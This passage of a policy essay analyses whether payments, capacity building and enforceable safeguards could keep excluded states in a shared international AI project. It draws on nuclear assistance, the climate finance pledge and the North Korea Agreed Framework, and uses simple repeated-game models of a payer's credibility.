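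Some kinds of capacity would help a rival very little. Clare and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, and they consider defensive AI, such as tools against cyberattacks, less risky than most other forms. They cite as a precedent the United States' sharing of data on objects in space, even with China, to prevent satellite collisions. A development fund could safely make such gifts, but a shared project could not rely on them to keep its members from leaving, because countries that left would still keep most of the benefit.

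### The case for independence

When a benefit is easy to withdraw, the recipient depends on whoever can withdraw it. Clare and colleagues compare control of AI with control of oil or the financial system, which powerful countries already use to extract concessions. A payer that could cut off a country for joining a rival project could also make the same threat in a trade dispute. The US government's sudden order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed foreign governments how quickly access can end.

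Developing countries have asked for something more lasting. The United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the co-chairs' summary of the July dialogue, which found growing agreement that AI would bring its promised benefits only if countries built capacity, "not access alone". *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for technology transfer and for national control over data used to train AI. The UN's financing report argues that having some computing equipment inside each country would strengthen its autonomy and let it adapt models to local needs. The report warns that without such help, many countries may only buy AI designed elsewhere or supply resources for it.

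This argument about fairness also bears on stability. If a country thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the payer will cut it off for some unrelated reason, a $5 billion package is worth only $4 billion to it, which is too little to keep the country in the table from leaving. The fear of being cut off is also a motive for building a national project, so a payer that relied entirely on revocable benefits could create the rival it was trying to prevent.

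A payer could combine the two approaches by letting every member keep enough local computing power and trained staff to run public services, and offering much larger amounts of hosted computing on condition that the member stays. The permanent part would not deter defection, but it would make members less afraid of relying on the conditional part. The permanent part would also have to remain well below what a frontier project needs. Belfield estimates that a single training run would take five gigawatts, so a national data centre could be useful while remaining far too small to support a serious rival.

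### What nuclear assistance did

Governments have tried a bargain of this kind with nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their facilities and helps them use the technology. A member can withdraw under Article X with three months' notice, and its scientists would keep what they had learned.

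India's case shows that a country can use peaceful nuclear aid to build a nuclear explosive. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. American facilities also trained more than a thousand Indian scientists. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but it used plutonium from the reactor in the nuclear device it exploded in 1974. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not broken the Article IV bargain.

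Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) tested whether India was typical, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

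Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examines help from the IAEA itself. The agency's technical cooperation also covers subjects such as medicine and farming, so the paper separates out projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel. Countries that received fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to have weapons programmes. This is the more worrying result for a capacity fund, because the help came from an international body whose purpose included preventing proliferation.

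Neither study can completely separate the effect of assistance from the reasons countries sought it. A government already thinking about a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. Few countries have started weapons programmes, so the results also depend on a small number of cases. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig emphasised a much narrower category, sensitive assistance, which includes weapons designs, bomb-grade material and plants for producing it.

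*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2017) challenged the wider claim. Miller accepted that a nuclear energy programme makes a country technically better able to build a bomb, but argued that its political effects work against proliferation. Foreign governments watch the country more closely and are more likely to discover a secret weapons programme. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, since its power stations may depend on imported fuel, parts and finance. About thirty countries produce nuclear power and only seven of them have nuclear weapons, which supports Miller's argument.

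South Korea shows how this dependence can work. In the 1970s it planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for weapons. The United States pressed it to stop, partly by threatening to hold up financing for its power reactors, and South Korea dropped the purchase. It valued the reactors highly and could not easily complete them alone, so m was large and k was small. India could run its research reactor without further foreign help, so its k was much larger.

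On this reading, Fuhrmann and Miller are both partly right. Civilian assistance improves a country's outside option, but continued dependence on the supplier gives the country a reason not to use it. Which effect is stronger depends on what the supplier provides. A fund that trained AI researchers and handed over model weights would resemble the fuel-cycle assistance in Brown and Kaplow's study, while one that supplied hosted computing every year would be closer to the Korean reactors.

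### Where AI differs

Inspectors can track uranium by weighing it and sealing the storeroom, but these methods don't work for model weights, because a defector can secretly copy them and leave the original in place. A nuclear supplier can also sell a power station without selling the means of making bomb material, whereas the same AI chips, and often the same model, serve both peaceful and military purposes. A fund therefore has fewer ways to give useful AI capacity without helping a rival.

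Two other differences make AI capacity safer to share than nuclear technology. AI chips fall behind within a few years, whereas a research reactor can run for decades, so the payer has more chances to check whether the country has kept its side of the bargain. A small AI programme also cannot at present produce a frontier model, whereas a small nuclear programme can produce a bomb, as North Korea's did. A few thousand donated chips would therefore add little to most countries' outside options. If developers found much cheaper ways to train frontier models, however, chips that a fund had given away as harmless could become more useful to a country that broke the agreement.

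## Whether excluded states could trust the payer

A government that gives up a rival AI project in return for yearly payments has to rely on the payer for decades. If the payer is a company, the body distributing the money can at least sue it. No court can make a powerful state pay, so the recipient has to judge whether that state will remain willing to pay.

### How much a payer will keep paying

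Suppose one state has promised to pay another to stay in a shared project. Each period, the recipient stays in, which is worth B to the payer, and the payer then decides whether to pay the promised sum, T. If the payer ever fails to pay, the recipient leaves for good. The payer values each period d times as much as the one before, where d is between 0 and 1.

A payer that always keeps its promise gains B − T in every period, which is worth (B − T) ÷ (1 − d) today. A payer that stops gains the whole of B once and nothing afterwards. It will therefore keep paying if

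(B − T) ÷ (1 − d) ≥ B,

which simplifies to

T ≤ d × B.

If d is 0.9 and B is 100, the payer will pay up to 90. At 90, it keeps 10 each period, worth 100 in total, the same as it would get by keeping the full 100 once and losing the recipient.

The limit depends on the recipient carrying out its threat. A poor country that needed the money might leave for one period and then come back. The payer would then risk much less by cheating, and its limit would fall to about 47.

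### When the payer no longer needs anyone

Suppose the payer's AI gets so far ahead that rival projects hardly matter to the payer. The recipient's cooperation is then worth only 10 a period instead of 100, so the limit falls from 90 to 9, and a payer that had promised 50 would stop paying.

The condition does not include the payer's wealth, so a dominant state might find 50 easier to afford than before and still have less reason to pay it. The Windfall Clause makes this worse because the sum owed rises with the winner's profits, so the largest payments would fall due when the host state least needed the countries expecting them.

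If everyone knew when dominance would arrive, the promise could fail long before then. The payer would have no reason to make the last payment before that date, so the recipient would leave one period earlier. That would remove the reason for the payment before it, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about the date helps sustain the promise. If dominance has a one-in-five chance of arriving each period and would end the payments, the limit until then is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100, or 72. A promise of 50 would hold until dominance arrived, but the recipient would still risk losing the money after that.

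*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Both would therefore have reason to agree to share while neither knows who will win. But once one had won, it would have no incentive to share, so the agreement would need some way to bind the winner.

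### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Michel Justen's 2024 essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers what the United States might get in return for sharing the benefits of AI. Sharing might bring states into a coalition on safe development, as in Chips for Peace, or secure the American lead so that the leading project has time for safety work. The United States might give a competitor mainly defensive AI tools if the competitor stops certain high-risk development and does not steal model weights. It might give a supplier such as Taiwan money and military protection in return for chips and stronger export controls against competitors.

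Justen distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Financial aid, or monitored access to models at least a generation behind the best, would usually leave the balance of power between giver and receiver largely unchanged. Sharing model weights or offensive military technology, or granting a veto over frontier development, would change it. The distinction is blurry because a very lucrative payment that the United States could never take back would also begin to shift power.

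Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China might worry that the United States would break the agreement and keep the technology, leaving China with little in return for stopping. Power sharing could address this worry because it gives the recipient some means of enforcing the agreement, while a payer that only promises benefits can stop providing them.

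The essay suggests ways to make promises more credible, including a record of keeping them, international oversight, formal treaties, escrow and small reversible steps. It warns that all of these might fail if a state got so far ahead that it could break its commitments with few consequences. Other governments might refuse a deal because they believed this could happen, even if they were wrong.

### Testing the safeguards

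Justen leaves that problem open. Patell and Guest (2026) address a version of it in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. They don't study payments, but a payer has to overcome the same doubts.

A good reputation would probably help only a little. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments can punish the United States only if it still needs something from them. A government's intentions can also change after an election or as it gains power. When payments are repeated, reputation matters if cheating one state alarms the others. If the cooperation of ten states is worth 10 each to the payer, and all of them would leave after one missed payment, the payer risks losing 100 instead of 10. But if the payer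 became dominant, the cooperation of all ten could become less valuable to it at once.

Reversible steps protect the recipient better. Justen suggests that China could halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. The possibility of a restart would give the United States a reason to keep its word, at least until the idle programme fell too far behind to matter.

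The table shows how four other safeguards affect a payer that promised 50 a period and then became dominant. Without a safeguard, the payer's limit is 9.

| Safeguard | Effect on the limit | What would secure the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Rises to 10 if the payer pays at the start of each period | A lump sum of 500 before dominance |
| Payer's assets held abroad | Rises by a tenth of the assets' value | Assets worth 410 to the payer |
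| Voting rights for recipients | None if the payer can ignore the vote | Votes that the payer cannot override |
| Recipient's control over chip supply | Rises with the payer's need for chips | Cooperation still worth about 56 a period |

A lump sum protects the recipient but gives it no reason to stay in the agreement, so a neutral trustee would have to hold the 500 in escrow and release it gradually while the recipient stayed in. The two states would then have to trust the trustee instead of each other. But paying early would not prove that the payer was peaceful. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state would also pay to avoid a preventive attack, since it would have even more to gain from reaching dominance undisturbed.

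The payer could hold assets abroad that it would lose if it broke its commitments. It would need to put up 410, more than eight periods' payments, and would still have to value the assets at 410 after AI had made it much richer. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. A dominant state might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so before the holder destroyed them. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

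Voting rights, such as those in Bostrom's model of foreign shareholding, could let recipients block a decision to stop paying. But the host state could override their votes, because it writes the laws that govern the company and can send police into its data centres. Votes would be more secure if the hardware enforced them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores a related idea, that mechanisms in AI hardware would help assure major states that AI development will not upset the balance of power among them. Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop.

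Control over chip supply is the most promising of the four because it gives the payer a continuing reason to cooperate. Belfield notes that companies in American allies dominate the middle of the chip supply chain, especially ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, but also firms in South Korea and Japan. Their governments could respond to a missed payment by withholding equipment or chips. They could also protect poorer members by agreeing to treat a missed payment to any member as a breach against all. This protection would last only until the payer could make the chips itself, and it would require those governments to be willing to anger a state that helps defend them.

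### The $100 billion climate promise

Rich countries have promised poorer ones large yearly payments before. In the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), they committed to a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. The money could come from public or private sources. The Accord set no share for each donor, so it was hard to say which country was responsible for a shortfall.

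Donors first reached their $100 billion climate finance target in 2022, two years late, with a total of $115.9 billion (OECD, *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment*, 2024). Climate Home News' *Rich nations meet $100bn climate finance goal* reports that they raised $89.6 billion in 2021 and that the delay fuelled distrust between rich and poor countries. The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024 (OECD, *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal*, 2026).

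Oxfam argues that these figures overstate what donors provided. Of the $106 billion in public money for 2024, $69 billion was loans, many of them on market terms, according to Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion*. Counting only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift, and adjusting for projects whose connection to climate is overstated, Oxfam estimates that donors provided $33–45 billion in 2024. Its *Climate Finance Shadow Report* gives $28–35 billion for 2022, the year donors officially met the goal.

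The OECD's method is closer to the wording of the Accord, which promised to "mobilize" money rather than give it. But a government deciding whether to stay in a shared AI project should use a method like Oxfam's, because a loan on market terms is little better than one it could get from a bank. A stabilizing agreement should therefore state how much the payments are worth as grants and set each donor's share.

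Even by the official count, funding for the poorest countries fell from $11.1 billion in 2022 to $9.6 billion in 2024, while the overall total rose. A possible reason, based on the repeated game, is that countries with few emissions have little cooperation to withdraw. Nearly two-thirds of the money was for limiting climate change rather than adapting to it, and donors gain more from emissions cuts in larger economies.

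American pledges have proved especially fragile. The United States had pledged more to the Green Climate Fund than any other country, but in February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled $4 billion of those pledges, according to *Trump rescinds $4B in US pledges for UN climate fund* (Mathiesen, 2025). In January 2026 the United States left the fund, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury reported in *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026). The Treasury linked this to the administration's decision to withdraw from the UN climate convention, a treaty that the Senate had approved in 1992. Ratification had not protected the promise from a change of government. The OECD's figures stop at 2024, so they do not show whether other donors have made up the difference.

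### The deal with North Korea

The 1994 Agreed Framework is a closer parallel, because the payers were buying restraint. North Korea agreed to freeze the reactors that could supply plutonium for bombs and to let inspectors monitor them. In return, the United States would organise a consortium to build two modern power reactors, which are less suited to making weapons, by a target date of 2003. North Korea would also receive 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year until the first reactor was finished.

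The *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (IAEA, 1994) used the kind of phased steps that Justen recommends, which let each side hold something back in case the other cheated. North Korea had to freeze its reactors within a month, but it did not have to finish dismantling them until the new ones were complete. It also had to satisfy the inspectors about its past nuclear activities before the consortium delivered key nuclear components.

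The freeze lasted eight years and probably kept North Korea from making a large amount of material for nuclear weapons. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (1998) estimated in *Breach of Contract in Korea* that without the freeze, the country could have gained the capacity to make enough for 10 to 12 nuclear devices a year.

The payers were unreliable throughout. The cost of the oil rose from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) describes the yearly search for funding as a continuing problem. In October 1998 Congress balked at providing $35 million. The Senate would approve the money only if the president certified that North Korea was not supplying missiles to countries that sponsored terrorism, although the deal had never covered missiles. The consortium did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002, when completion was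 still many years away.

North Korea was also cheating, with a secret programme to enrich uranium that offered another route to a bomb. After the United States confronted it in October 2002, the consortium stopped delivering oil. North Korea then announced that it would restart its frozen facilities, expelled the inspectors and declared that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The consortium formally abandoned the new reactors in 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Some American officials had wanted to end the deal anyway. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the enrichment intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for".

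The repeated game alone cannot explain why Congress hesitated over $35 million, which was surely far less than the freeze was worth to the United States. The condition treats the payer as one decision-maker, but the lawmakers who voted on the oil had their own political reasons to oppose it. An AI fund would be safer if the payer deposited several years' money at the start instead of needing a new vote every year.

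Stopping the oil punished North Korea for the enrichment programme, but it also ended the freeze on plutonium. Spent fuel containing enough plutonium for several weapons had remained in the country throughout, so North Korea could use it as soon as the deal collapsed.

### What governments are asking for

Governments outside the leading AI powers have been asking for control and capacity more than money. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements that eleven of them made in September 2026. India's foreign minister defended each country's right to develop its own models. Barbados and South Africa wanted a part in writing the rules. The Democratic Republic of Congo supported the proposed UN capacity fund, and Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. South Korea came closest to proposing a dividend, with a plan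 to spread the benefits of AI through services such as healthcare and housing. In Jahangir and Hendrix's summary, none of the eleven asked for a share of AI companies' profits.

Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". This warning is a problem for any payer that wants other countries to give up frontier projects while it keeps its own.

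China and Russia have made similar arguments. In a position paper submitted to a UN meeting in July 2026, China called for equal AI sovereignty, according to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that AI should serve all countries instead of a narrow circle of states and corporations, according to *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026) in the state outlet Sputnik.

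A government that calls for sovereignty at the UN can still accept money in private, but poorer countries have good reasons to want more than a promise of payment. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that international benefit sharing has rarely corrected imbalances of power. For example, countries that provide genetic material for medical research have usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics.

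### Major powers

A major power that fears for its survival might refuse any sum of money and insist on shared control. It would need a veto that worked, or enough AI of its own to harm a payer that broke the agreement.

Patell and Guest give some reasons why weaker assurances might be enough. An adversary may doubt that decisive dominance is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that the United States would abuse it. It may also expect to catch up later, in which case the assurances need to last only until then. Under this uncertainty, several imperfect safeguards together might reassure it.

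The argument is more convincing for preventing a war than for preventing a rival project. Attacking the United States would be extremely dangerous, so modest reassurance could be enough to make waiting the better choice. Continuing to develop AI is much safer and also provides insurance against American dominance. China would probably need a share of control as well as money to give that up.

### Smaller states

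Most countries would be far easier to persuade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that the United States and China together could attract nearly all other states to an agreement, partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure. More than 60 countries have published national AI strategies, but only a few have backed them with dedicated computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026).

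A country that would gain only 5 by leaving could trust even the dominant payer in the earlier example, whose limit is 9, as long as the country's cooperation is still worth 10 to the payer. If the country could neither build a rival project nor supply one, the payer would lose almost nothing by cheating it. The payer may therefore have little reason to keep its promises to states that would gain little by leaving.

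Some excluded states have other sources of bargaining power. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. India could make access to its customers depend on continued payments, perhaps on behalf of a group of countries. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI to their mineral resources in their UN statements.

### A partial fund

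In the three-state example, a fund of 19 was no better than no fund. But a real payer would not know the exact amount needed, so a partial fund could still help. Suppose ten states would each gain between 0 and 10 by leaving, with every amount equally likely. Paying each state 5 would keep about half of them in.

The value of preventing only half of the rival projects depends on how much harm one defector can do. If each additional project makes the race somewhat more dangerous, as in Gan's model, preventing half of them is well worth paying for. If a single defection would break up the shared project, all ten states have to stay, and the chance that they all will is about one in a thousand.

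A smaller promise is also easier to believe. If each state's cooperation were still worth 10 to a dominant payer, the payer would have reason to keep paying each state 5, but not 10.
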